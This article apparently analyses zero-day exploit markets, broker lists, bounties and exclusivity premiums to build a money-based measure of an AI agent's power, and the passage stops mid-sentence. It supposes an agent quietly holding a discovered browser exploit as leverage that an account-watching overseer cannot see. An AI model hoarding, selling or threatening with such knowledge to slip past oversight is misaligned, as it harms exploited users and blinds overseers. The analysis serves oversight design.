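# Zero-day exploit prices as a measure of the power that secret knowledge gives

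## Zero-days, their buyers, and power measured in money

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the product's maker does not know about or has not fixed. The word also covers code that attacks such a flaw. Software companies pay for reports of zero-days so that they can fix their products, governments pay for working attacks, and brokers buy from finders to resell. This mostly secret trade is one of the few that put a price on knowledge that loses most of its value once everyone has it. Such prices are relevant to the oversight of artificial intelligence because an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, with tools and sometimes a budget) can gain power without gaining money. A designer who wants to measure the agent's power in money therefore needs a way to account for what it knows.

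Suppose such an agent has a budget of $10,000 and a job testing web applications. While working, on computer time its operator has already paid for, it finds an unpatched flaw in a widely used browser. It still has $10,000 and owns nothing new, so an overseer who watches only the accounts sees no change. Yet the agent may now be able to take control of other people's machines, or to sell the finding for many times its budget.

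The imagined case is plausible. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects the public results for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in it over two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla later credited a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, with identifying 271 bugs for the Firefox 150 release. Mozilla collaborated on those searches and the findings went into repairs, whereas in the imagined case nobody has yet decided what to do with the finding.

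### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design forbids, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain some access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be difficult. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an input that crashes a program may give an attacker nothing to build on, and that an exploit that works in a test configuration may still fail against a hardened target.

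The best inside view of this work comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) use those data and distinguish a proof of concept, which shows that an attack can succeed in one case or version, from a fully functional exploit, which works on every version the buyer cares about and often comes with instructions for the operator. Some vulnerabilities never become fully functional exploits. The researchers behind the data found one in a commonly used wireless application but set it aside because they judged it too much effort to exploit. They checked it occasionally to see whether a newer flaw had made it usable.

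An exploit chain combines several exploits to get past successive layers of defence. Browsers are the standard example because they run web pages inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions. An attacker who takes over the part of the browser that draws the page is still inside the sandbox and needs another exploit to get out. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, describes a chain of three flaws against Chrome on Android phones, with one in the page-drawing component, one in a graphics library and one in the driver for the graphics chip. The agent's browser flaw may therefore be only the first link in a chain. If so, its worth depends on whether the agent has the other links, can find them, or can sell to someone who has them.

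An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public but still works on systems whose owners have not installed the patch. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers need zero-days to reach organisations that patch diligently, but can use older vulnerabilities against those that don't. Publishing a vulnerability therefore limits what its holder can do with it, but the holder can still use it against unpatched systems.

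Definitions of "zero-day" vary, so published counts measure different things. Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, include any exploitable vulnerability for which the vendor has released no fix, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Charrier and colleagues, at Google, include only vulnerabilities that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public, and they count 90 for 2025. RAND's wider definition is the relevant one for measuring power, because the agent in the opening case has not attacked anyone.

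### What the buyers want

Software vendors want to fix the flaw, and many run bug bounty programmes that pay for reported vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues observe that a bounty usually pays for responsible disclosure and enough evidence for the vendor to act, so a proof of concept generally suffices. Once users have installed the patch, knowing about the flaw no longer gives the finder access to their systems.

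Governments want to use the flaw, so they need an exploit that works reliably and, often, without detection. Ablon and Bogart report that some customers specify the software and configuration they want to attack, while others name a target organisation and leave the method to the developer. The buyers they describe generally required the seller to offer the exploit to nobody else. Other groups also use zero-days. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, firms that supply spyware to paying customers, than to traditional state espionage groups, the first time their tracking had shown this. They attributed another nine to financially motivated groups. Criminals also buy exploits, in what Ablon and Bogart call the black market. They call the trade with software vendors the white market, and the trade with governments and their contractors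 the gray market.

Brokers buy exploits to resell them. A finder without government contacts can sell to a broker who has them, but risks losing control over where the exploit ends up. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties. A former broker told the two researchers that there was "no money or future in being a broker", and by 2017 well-connected developers preferred to deal with customers directly.

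Brokers have nonetheless stayed in business. On 24 February 2026 the American government announced sanctions against one of them, a Russian firm known as Operation Zero, in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that the firm had offered rewards for exploits in American-built software. According to the Treasury, it had also acquired at least eight cyber tools created for the American government's exclusive use.

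A single flaw can thus become several products, each with its own price. Pesoli and colleagues express the price of a security finding as a function of five factors: its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity and operational constraints, the legal and disclosure risk, and the available substitutes. The cost of producing the finding limits supply but does not determine the price. The list does not include what the holder could do with the finding; the closest factor is usefulness to the buyer.

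### Power as an ability

Power, in the sense needed for the agent, is the ability to bring about outcomes. The political theorist Peter Morriss worked out the implications of this definition in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). *On the measure of power and the power of measure* (Guzzini 2009) summarises his central point, that power is a capacity to effect some action rather than a thing someone owns or an event that takes place. Guzzini's illustration is an effervescent tablet, which has the disposition to dissolve even while it is dry in its packet. For the agent, the resource is knowledge of the flaw, the ability is being able to take over browsers, and the exercise would be an actual intrusion. On the day of the discovery, the agent has the knowledge and probably some of the ability, but has not carried out an intrusion.

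Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, credits Morriss with the label "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of recognising power only when someone visibly uses it. Anyone who measured attackers' power by counting the zero-days caught in attacks would commit this fallacy. Morriss called the opposite error, equating power with the resources that give it, the "vehicle fallacy". Measuring power in money risks this second fallacy, because money is a resource.

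In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Keith Dowding (2008), a political scientist in the rational choice tradition, defends the resource view against Morriss. He argues that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy so long as the resources are measured relationally. The power of a sum of money, for instance, depends on how much everyone else has. This reply seems right, and it applies well to exploits. What a browser exploit enables depends on how many people run that browser, how fast they patch it, and who else holds the same exploit. A price might reflect all of these factors or very little of them.

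Dowding also takes from Morriss a distinction between ability and ableness. Roughly, ability is what an agent could do if conditions were suitable, and ableness is what it can do in the conditions it faces. An agent with a perfect browser exploit but no internet connection has the ability to take over machines and lacks the ableness. Both matter to an overseer, because a connection is easier to get than an exploit.

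Dowding also distinguishes outcome power from social power, which here is the difference between using an exploit and bargaining with it. Outcome power is an actor's capacity to cause a result or contribute to it, and social power is the capacity to do so by deliberately changing the incentives of others (quoted in *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund's 2005 critique of Dowding's approach). If the agent breaks into a company's network, it exercises outcome power. If it gets the company to pay by threatening to break in, it exercises social power without having to run the exploit. Lukes and Haglund add that the powerful often constrain others without deliberately doing anything, since people adjust to what they expect. A firm that only suspects the agent of holding such an exploit may start to treat the agent differently.

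Parietti objects that definitions of this kind are circular. "Can" means "has the power to", so saying that someone has power if they can get something done amounts to saying that they have power if they have it. This may well be correct about the concept of power, but it only slightly weakens the case for a measure of it. Parietti accepts that social scientists can identify a civil war from conditions that do not fully define one. A measure of an agent's power can work the same way, provided its designer specifies which outcomes matter and checks that the measured value rises when the agent becomes able to cause more of them.

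### Adding the exploit to the account

A monetary power proxy is a measure of an agent's power that adds up, in money, what the agent holds or can spend. In its simplest form:

M = C + q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Here C is the agent's cash, each q is the quantity of an asset it holds, and each p is that asset's market price. If the agent in the opening case also holds 1,000 hours of server time that sell for $2 an hour, M is $12,000.

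Measuring power in money appeals to designers mostly for practical reasons. The inputs come from account records and price lists, so nobody has to guess what the agent intends. The values of different kinds of asset can be added into one total for a single agent or for a group of agents working together. That total can also be capped. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer that would take M above $50,000. Proposals to measure AI power in money already exist, and what they would need in order to include exploits is discussed after the evidence on prices.

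According to an old argument, no such total can measure power. Guzzini (2010) argues in *Power analysis* that money measures wealth because people exchange goods for it, whereas politics has no equivalent currency, a point he traces to the French thinker Raymond Aron. Resources can go into one index only if they are fungible, meaning freely exchangeable, and often they are not. For example, nuclear weapons may be of little help in getting another state to change its monetary policy. Diplomats do sometimes agree on a rough ranking of powers, but Guzzini regards that as a convention, which lasts as long as people accept it.

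A monetary proxy for an AI agent is also a convention, and it plainly misleads when applied to knowledge. M is $12,000 both the day before the discovery and the day after, because no transaction took place. Knowledge also behaves differently from the other assets in the sum. The agent can sell it and still have it, or copy it at no cost, and its value depends on what other people do not know.

Exploits are an unusual kind of knowledge in that buyers do quote prices for them, up to several million dollars for the most demanding chains. This suggests a repair, which is to add each exploit the agent knows at its market price:

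M* = M + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

Each e is the price of one known exploit. If the agent's browser exploit would sell for $300,000 (an illustrative figure), M* rises from $12,000 to $312,000 on discovery. This correctly signals to the overseer that the agent has gained power. Whether the size of the increase is meaningful is much less certain, because of exclusivity, shelf life and exploits that never reach a buyer.

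Government buyers pay partly for the seller's silence. If much of an exploit's price is for being its only holder, the price overstates what an agent can do with the exploit when others also have it. The agent may be unable to tell whether others have it, and the American government's experience with Operation Zero suggests that even the original owner of an exclusive tool can lose exclusivity through theft.

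An exploit's value also depends on its shelf life, the time from finding a vulnerability until it is fixed or made public. Unlike cash, which stays in an account until someone spends it, an exploit can lose most of its force overnight because a vendor issued a patch, possibly without knowing that anyone was using the flaw. A proxy that records the price once and never updates it will therefore stop matching the agent's actual abilities. Some sellers already price for time. Ablon and Bogart describe leases, usually exclusive, that typically run for about two years.

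The exploits that nobody sells may be the hardest to count. One development group estimated, for Ablon and Bogart, that half of the exploits it built were shelved. A market price records what a buyer would pay for an exploit. An agent that keeps its exploit has leverage instead, meaning what it can bring about, or make others do, by using the exploit, threatening to use it or withholding it. That leverage could be worth far less than the market price to an agent with no targets in reach, and far more to one whose aims money cannot buy. For a designer who has set a ceiling on M*, underestimating this leverage is the more dangerous error, because the reading would be under the ceiling while the agent's power was well above it.

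## What exploit buyers offer and what they have paid

Calculating the adjusted proxy M* requires a price for every exploit the agent knows. Many prices are public, but for the iPhone alone they range from a $1,000 award for a minor flaw to an advertised $20 million. Some of this spread comes from the secrecy of the trade, but much of it arises because people use "the price of an exploit" for several different goods and often quote an offer as if it were a sale.

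### Defects, exploits, chains and access

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four goods: the defect (the bare flaw), the exploit primitive, the full chain, and access. An exploit primitive is one proven step of an attack, such as a way to read memory that should be off limits. Access, for example to a person's messages or location, is what the end customer usually wants.

The four sell for very different sums. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors for repair, usually pays $500 to $150,000, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $100,000 for a working exploit that turns limited access to a Windows computer into full control, and $5 million to $7 million for a "zero-click" chain that takes over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* takes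 both figures from Crowdfense's price list as of April 2026. For access, the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, according to an American indictment of March 2025 that Ellis cites.

These prices buy different things, so they cannot be compared directly. A customer who pays $10,000 for an inbox gets access to one target and has no reason to care whether the contractor used a zero-day, an n-day or a stolen password. For $7 million, a customer gets a chain that works on any iPhone of the right version, but has to supply the operators, servers and targets. Someone also has to keep the chain working as Apple changes its software. In an illustration by Ellis, upkeep of a $7 million chain costs $200,000 a month, so total upkeep would exceed the purchase price after about three years.

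Access also gets cheaper in bulk. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled, includes a leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for spying on ten phones, or $115,000 a phone in all. Using the same spyware on a hundred more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each, which is over 90% less per phone.

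Even for one app and one buyer, the price depends on how much of the attack the seller delivers. In March 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $500,000 for an exploit against the messaging app Telegram that needs one click from the target, up to $1.5 million for one that needs no click, and up to $4 million for a full chain. An overseer who valued the agent's single browser flaw at the price of a full chain could overstate its worth several times over.

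### What brokers advertise

Crowdfense's price list is unusually detailed. According to TrendAI, the broker offers $5 million for a zero-click chain against Android phones, $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a one-click chain against the Safari browser, and $2 million to $3 million for a similar chain against Chrome on phones. For desktop computers, it offers up to $1.5 million for a Chrome chain, $1 million for a zero-click takeover of Windows, and $300,000 for a Firefox chain. An exploit that runs code remotely can earn $500,000 if it works against common web server software, $100,000 against Cisco or Fortinet network equipment, and $50,000 against home routers.

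On this list, the agent's discovery could raise M* by up to $300,000 if the browser is Firefox and by up to $1.5 million if it is desktop Chrome, provided the agent has the rest of the chain. Without the rest, the price is negotiable. In a 2024 announcement quoted by Security Affairs, Crowdfense said that it evaluates partial chains case by case and prices them proportionally.

TrendAI, a security company that runs the Zero Day Initiative and so competes with brokers for findings, argues that exploits for network equipment are underpriced for the access they give. Attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of organisations, yet its list price is about a fiftieth that of a phone exploit chain. The comparison shows that list prices do not rank exploits by how many systems they open, though it does not establish what the access is worth in money. A plausible reason is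 that flaws in such equipment are easier to find, so buyers would not need to pay much for them however many victims each one reaches.

Two other brokers have advertised far higher sums. One of them, Operation Zero, raised its top offer for exploit chains against iPhones and Android phones from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. It is doubtful whether that offer still stands. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that the firm's founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, lowered it to $2.5 million in August 2025, but Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) still put it at up to $20 million that month. The American sanctions of February 2026 generally bar Americans from dealing with the firm, so many finders could not lawfully accept its price.

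Advanced Security Solutions launched in the United Arab Emirates in August 2025, offering up to $20 million for exploits that take over any smartphone by text message. It offered up to $15 million for a complete compromise of an iPhone or Android phone and up to $10 million for similar exploits against Windows or Linux. Red Hot Cyber notes that the firm's owners and customers are unknown. The firm was also too new to have a record of paying such amounts, and a new broker can get attention at little cost by making very high offers.

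Buyers differ even on which exploits are worth more. Advanced Security Solutions offered up to $5 million for Chrome and $1 million for Safari, whereas Crowdfense's maximum offer is higher for Safari than for Chrome. If one agent had a Chrome chain and another had a Safari chain, an overseer who switched from one price list to the other would reverse their ranking, although neither agent had learned anything.

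Press accounts of Crowdfense's prices for messaging apps conflict as well. 9to5Mac gives $3 million to $5 million each for iMessage and WhatsApp on the 2024 list, while Red Hot Cyber gives up to $8 million. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* mentions up to $9 million, but for chains delivered by SMS or MMS. Some of the difference may come from confusing control of the app with control of the whole phone through the app. TrendAI's later record of the list has iMessage as an entry point for the $5 million to $7 million iPhone chain and WhatsApp as one for the $5 million Android chain. That fits the lower range better, so the $8 million figure is best left out of any calculation.

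### What vendors pay for reports

Software vendors have raised their rewards too. Apple (2025) doubled its top award to $2 million, for zero-click chains comparable to those in commercial spyware, and bonuses can bring a single payment above $5 million. The maximum rose from $250,000 to $1 million for a one-click chain, and from $250,000 to $500,000 for breaking into a locked device that the attacker physically holds.

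Apple also pays much less for part of an attack. A researcher who runs code in Apple's browser engine and then escapes its sandbox can receive up to $300,000, and an exploit that stays inside the sandbox earns less. The reward rises to $1 million if the chain goes on to run unapproved code with any permission the attacker chooses. In its zero-click and one-click categories, Apple pays the stated reward only for a full chain.

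Few finders earn close to the maximum. Between 2020 and October 2025 Apple awarded over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each. Some listed rewards had gone unclaimed, including the $1 million Apple offered for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, which nobody had demonstrated at the time.

Rewards also change with the vendor's priorities. Weeks after the increase, Apple cut its rewards for flaws in macOS, the Mac operating system, by 50 to 83 percent, according to findings by the security researcher Csaba Fitzl that Saleem reports in *Does Apple Hate Macs?* Apple had announced that it would pay less for kinds of attack it rarely sees in practice. The flaws were no less useful to an attacker after the cut. If M* had used bounty prices, the measured power of an agent with a macOS exploit would have dropped by half or more, even though its abilities stayed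 the same.

Google paid about $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to ForkLog. At Crowdfense's prices, that would buy about three iPhone chains. Google set its record for a single reward in 2022, when it paid $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws. Contest prizes are lower still. At Pwn2Own, the Zero Day Initiative's hacking competition, the prize for a full phone chain was $250,000 in 2023. TrendAI estimates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much as Pwn2Own for phone chains, and attributes the premium to secrecy.

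Apple says it raised its rewards to encourage more intensive research. The number of reports has since grown, mostly because of AI tools rather than price. The tools were helping people find real flaws faster but were also producing many false reports, and a person still had to check each one. In August 2026 Apple confirmed to the Financial Times that it limits how many reports each researcher can submit, according to *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026).

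MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that the security start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One of them could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario could not report it because it had reached Apple's submission limit. Apple later contacted the company, and researchers can ask for a higher limit. The programme stayed open, though Apple's rules let it stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions.

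An agent that finds a flaw can't count on collecting the posted bounty. Apple pays only for the first complete report of an issue, so an agent that finds the same flaw a day later gets nothing, though it can still use the flaw until Apple ships the fix.

### Recorded payments

It is harder to find out what buyers have paid than what they offer. *Confirmed Historical Prices* collects about 150 figures and ranks them by the evidence behind them. Sales on a court record rank highest, followed by leaked invoices and contracts, government statements, and press reports with named sources. The paper does not count a sale as confirmed on weaker evidence, such as brokers' lists, forum advertisements, industry estimates, or press reports with anonymous sources.

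This order is sensible, but the compilation applies it loosely. Its section on court-confirmed and government-disclosed sales also includes leaked emails and newspaper reports, so the evidence for each figure has to be checked separately. The strong evidence is also unrepresentative because it leaves out sales that both parties kept secret. Sales mostly become public through a prosecution, a leak or a talkative seller.

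In a 2007 paper, the American security researcher Charlie Miller described one of the oldest cases. One government agency offered $10,000 for an exploit against the Linux operating system. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Bids for the same exploit thus differed by a factor of eight, and only a seller who knew several buyers could have discovered this.

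Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that intruders breached in 2015, show the bargaining in more detail. In 2014 the company bought exclusive rights to a Windows exploit for $95,000 after the seller had asked for $150,000. Crowdfense now offers $100,000 for the same kind of exploit, so the price has hardly changed in twelve years, whereas the top advertised price for an iPhone exploit chain rose from $500,000 in 2015 to $7 million in 2024. A designer who wanted to update old sale prices would need a separate correction for each kind of exploit, and there isn't enough public data to calculate one.

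The best-known government purchase is the FBI's. *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites a 2021 Washington Post report that the bureau paid Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, $900,000 in 2016 to get past the passcode of one iPhone 5C. Because the FBI already had the phone and needed the contents of that one device, the payment is closer to a price for access than to the price of an iPhone exploit. Today's $7 million offers are for attacks that work remotely on current models.

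The main evidence for total spending is a secret American budget that Edward Snowden leaked. In 2013 the National Security Agency set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. *Confirmed Historical Prices* puts prices at that time at $40,000 to $250,000, so the money would have bought between 100 and about 600 exploits. At $7 million each, it would have bought three. Because even expensive exploits sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars then, the budget is poor evidence of what the agency spends now.

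### Whether the lists run high or low

Sources disagree about whether exploits sell for more or less than published lists indicate. One firm told Ablon and Bogart, for their 2017 RAND study, that it charged three to five times the published list. *Confirmed Historical Prices*, citing a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, states that brokers have paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximums.

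Both claims can be true, because they concern different sales. A broker's list gives the prices the broker will pay a finder. The firm in the RAND study described what it charged its customers, who may also have been paying for testing, instructions and support. An agent that sells a raw finding to a broker should expect the lower price.

Ellis reports that two former brokers took a commission of about 15 to 17 percent of each deal, which is too small to explain a gap of this size. If most of the gap pays for the work of turning a finding into a dependable product, an agent that can do this work itself has something worth more than the finder's price.

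Lists can also be too low because they are old. Zelenyuk told TechCrunch in 2023 that Operation Zero's competitors, Crowdfense and Zerodium, probably paid more than their outdated lists showed. He had an interest in defending his own $20 million offer, but other evidence supports his claim. Crowdfense's top price for phone chains in 2023 was still the $3 million it had set in 2019, and in 2024 the company more than doubled it. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the European Union's institutions, recorded Zerodium's price for a zero-click WhatsApp exploit as up to $1.5 million. In 2021 the going rate for the Android version was $1.7 million to $8 million, according to leaked documents described in *A WhatsApp zero-day exploit can cost several million dollars* (Paganini, 2023).

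The evidence that list prices exceed actual payments is weaker than the precise percentages suggest. The example in *Confirmed Historical Prices* is Peter Williams, who sold Operation Zero eight stolen exploits for about $162,000 each while the firm was advertising $20 million. He received under 1 percent of the advertised maximum for each exploit, far below the claimed range of 30 to 70 percent. The $20 million was also for a full phone chain, and the compilation does not establish that Williams sold one. The safest conclusion is that a recent list gives a rough upper limit on what a finder will get, though an old list may not.

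The effect on M* is large. Crowdfense lists a Firefox chain at $300,000. If brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of the list price, the agent would receive $90,000 to $210,000. If it could sell a finished product directly to a government at three to five times the list price, it would receive $900,000 to $1.5 million. The same knowledge would therefore raise the agent's total from $12,000 to between $102,000 and about $1.5 million, depending on which customers it could reach.

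### Asking prices on criminal forums

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on criminal sites from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15 percent, and that some deals closed in under six hours. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the flaws on offer never received a public description. These flaws may have stayed secret, which would have preserved their value to the buyers, or many of them may never have existed, since BI.ZONE offers no independent confirmation that the exploits do what the sellers promise.

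Asking prices on such sites are mostly well below those for phone chains. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) records an asking price of $80,000 in May 2026 for an exploit against Joomla, another program for running websites. Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that the average asking price for exploits that run code remotely was $100,000 between January 2023 and September 2024, and warns that scams are common.

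EngineerIT reported that in May 2024 a seller on a forum advertised an exploit against Microsoft's email program Outlook for nearly $2 million. Crowdfense offers $300,000 for an exploit that runs code through Outlook. Nobody has shown that the advertised exploit worked or that anyone bought it, so an overseer can learn almost nothing from the asking price about what a holder could earn or do.

The table gives the main figures, with recorded payments first, then offers and asking prices.

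| Price | Object | Buyer | Date | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | Eight stolen exploits | Operation Zero | 2022–2025 | Court record, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| $10,000–$75,000 each | Access to an email account | Chinese state agencies | Indictment of 2025 | Prosecutors' allegation, in Ellis |
| $95,000 | Exclusive Windows exploit | Hacking Team | 2014 | Leaked emails, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
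| $25.1 million a year | Vulnerabilities of all kinds | National Security Agency | 2013 | Leaked budget, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| $50,000 | Linux exploit | American government agency | Published 2007 | Seller's own account, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| $900,000 | Unlocking one iPhone 5C | FBI | 2016 | Press report, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Over $35 million in total | Reports from more than 800 researchers | Apple | 2020–2025 | Buyer's statement, Apple |
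| About $17 million in total | Reports of flaws | Google | 2025 | Press report, ForkLog |
| $1.15 million | Access to ten phones | NSO Group's customers | 2016 | Leaked price list, in *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Up to $2 million before bonuses | Zero-click chain | Apple | From November 2025 | Bounty offer, Apple |
| $5 million–$7 million | Zero-click iPhone chain | Crowdfense | April 2026 | List price, in TrendAI |
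| $300,000 | Firefox chain, desktop | Crowdfense | April 2026 | List price, in TrendAI |
| $100,000 | Remote exploit for Cisco or Fortinet equipment | Crowdfense | April 2026 | List price, in TrendAI |
| Up to $20 million | iPhone or Android chain | Operation Zero | 2023 | Advertised offer, in SecurityWeek |
| Up to $20 million | Takeover of any smartphone by text message | Advanced Security Solutions | August 2025 | Advertised offer, in Red Hot Cyber |
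| $80,000 | Joomla exploit | None known | May 2026 | Forum asking price, in Positive Technologies |
| Nearly $2 million | Outlook exploit | None known | May 2024 | Forum asking price, in EngineerIT |

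## How much of the price is paid for exclusivity

Even a single buyer could be offered the agent's browser exploit at two prices, because sellers charge more if they promise to sell to nobody else. The large figures on brokers' lists are often for exclusive sales. *Dark Deals* (Pavlovskaia and Belousov, 2024) notes that the broker Zerodium's purchases were typically exclusive. If M* uses list prices, it may therefore include the extra charge for exclusivity.

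### A good that many people can hold

Any number of people can have the same exploit, including whoever sold it. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, points out that researchers who delete every trace of a flaw from their computers still know about it. They can only promise the buyer not to share it.

The holders nevertheless affect one another, because each use gives defenders a chance to notice the attack, and one patch blocks it for all of them. Pavlovskaia and Belousov, who studied criminal forums for the security company Kaspersky, report that exploits cost more when offered to only one buyer, partly because the vendor is then less likely to patch the flaw quickly.

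Buyers cannot check that a seller has kept a promise of exclusivity. A contract can demand a refund if the seller breaks that promise, but Miller expects that buyers would find it extremely difficult to prove that the seller had sold the vulnerability again or reported it to the vendor under another name. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities, said of the results of its policy, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

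A broker that buys an exploit exclusively may still sell it to several customers. The American broker Netragard (2010) required exclusivity from every researcher it bought from, yet its 2014 catalogue offered an exploit for Netgear equipment at $80,000 and one for Adobe Reader at $90,000, both on non-exclusive terms. Buying exclusively let Netragard decide how many customers would get each exploit. It was also willing to sell to software vendors, but only exclusively, presumably because it could not sell the exploit to anyone else once the vendor had fixed the flaw.

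### The Hacking Team emails

The best public record of exclusivity terms is Hacking Team's email archive, which leaked in July 2015. Tsyrklevich's case study *Hacking Team*, published the same month, uses the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with its suppliers from 2009 onwards. The useful figures date from 2013 to 2015.

Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelance developer, sold exploits for Adobe's Flash Player to Hacking Team for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000, all on non-exclusive terms. He asked about three times as much for exclusive rights. Tsyrklevich infers from this that Toropov often resold the exploits. Netragard's April 2014 catalogue provides some independent evidence, since it described a Flash exploit in the same words that Toropov had used to Hacking Team.

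Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, an exploit broker, asked for a much smaller premium. Its Firefox exploit cost $105,000 for exclusive use and $84,000 otherwise. Hacking Team began negotiating for it in December 2014, mainly to adapt it to Tor Browser, a privacy browser built on Firefox. The talks dragged on, and the broker sold the exploit to someone else.

The emails also cast doubt on the $95,000 sale of the exclusive Windows exploit, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* treats as complete. Tsyrklevich found that emails about it tapered off before testing began, and that the broker still listed the exploit as available in later updates. The $95,000 is therefore better treated as a negotiated price than as a payment.

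Hacking Team was an atypical buyer. Many vendors sold only to governments, so its suppliers tended to be small and unestablished. Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, told the company that an exclusive sale of an iPhone exploit could cost over a million dollars and that non-exclusive sales, which he had made before, would be cheaper. He didn't give a non-exclusive price, so the archive doesn't show how much cheaper they would be for the most expensive class of exploit.

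### What the ratio implies

The two pairs of prices allow a rough estimate of how many customers a seller expected. Let E be the exclusive price, P the non-exclusive price, and n the number of non-exclusive sales the seller expects to make in total. If the seller is indifferent between the two terms, both must bring in the same revenue:

E = n × P, so n = E / P

Toropov's n is about 3. For the Firefox exploit, n is $105,000 / $84,000 = 1.25, which could mean one certain sale and a one-in-four chance of a second. The share of the exclusive price that pays for exclusivity is (E − P) / E, or 1 − 1/n, which is about two-thirds for Toropov's exploits and one-fifth for the Firefox exploit. If the $300,000 list price for a Firefox chain is an exclusive price, its non-exclusive price would be $100,000 at Toropov's ratio and $240,000 at the broker's ratio of 1.25.

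The calculation assumes that later sales are as certain as the first and bring the same price, which is rarely true. A vendor may patch the flaw before the next customer pays. If m further customers would buy, and the exploit has a probability s of still working when each of them does, the condition becomes E = P × (1 + s × m). With s at one-half, Toropov's ratio of 3 implies four further customers instead of two. Later customers may also demand a lower price because others already have the exploit, and the same ratio would then imply more customers.

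Estimating the exclusivity premium from quoted prices assumes that the seller would be equally willing to sell on either terms at those prices. Toropov may have quoted a high exclusive price because he preferred to keep his other customers. The Firefox prices were opening offers from a broker that had come down from $150,000 to $95,000 on the Windows exploit. That 37 percent reduction is larger than the 20 percent gap between the two Firefox prices, so bargaining alone could have removed the premium.

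The price of exclusivity also depends on whether buyers trust the seller. Desautels told Infosecurity Magazine, in *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, that black-market sellers often sell the same vulnerability several times. A buyer who expects this will pay little for a promise of exclusivity, and a seller who intends to break the promise can accept little for it. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean that buyers are scarce or that they don't believe the seller. Two ratios from one second-tier customer are not enough to tell which, or to establish a standard exclusivity discount.

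### Paying to keep the vendor uninformed

*Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) models a market with one seller, one exploit and two kinds of buyer. Defenders, such as the software's vendor, want to fix the flaw, while offenders, such as police forces and intelligence agencies, want to use it. In the model, once any defender learns the details, a fix follows immediately and the exploit becomes worthless to every offender.

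Time runs from 0, when the exploit is ready for sale, to 1, when it would stop working anyway, for example because the vendor retires the software. The seller chooses the time T when it tells the defenders. If v(t) is a buyer's gain per unit of time at time t, an offender's total value is the integral of v(t) from 0 to T and a defender's is the integral from T to 1, so offenders want T to be late and defenders want it to be early.

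The seller gives all the offenders the full details at the start, before they bid, so that each can tell whether the exploit is new to it. The seller can still charge them for delay, because it controls when the defenders find out and tells them sooner if the offenders bid too little. Guo and colleagues prove that, if offenders must see the details before bidding, the seller loses no revenue by informing them all at the start. The proof covers sales in which no buyer can gain by misstating its value or lose by taking part.

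The worked example is an exploit for Chrome. The seller knows only that the offender values the exploit over its whole life at between $80,000 and $200,000, and that Google, the defender, values an immediate fix at between $500 and $15,000. *Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming* (2020), a companion paper, treats a gap this large between offender and defender as typical of this market.

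Suppose the true values are $150,000 and $10,000. To maximise expected revenue, the seller adjusts each bid for the chance that the buyer would have paid more, and then chooses T to maximise

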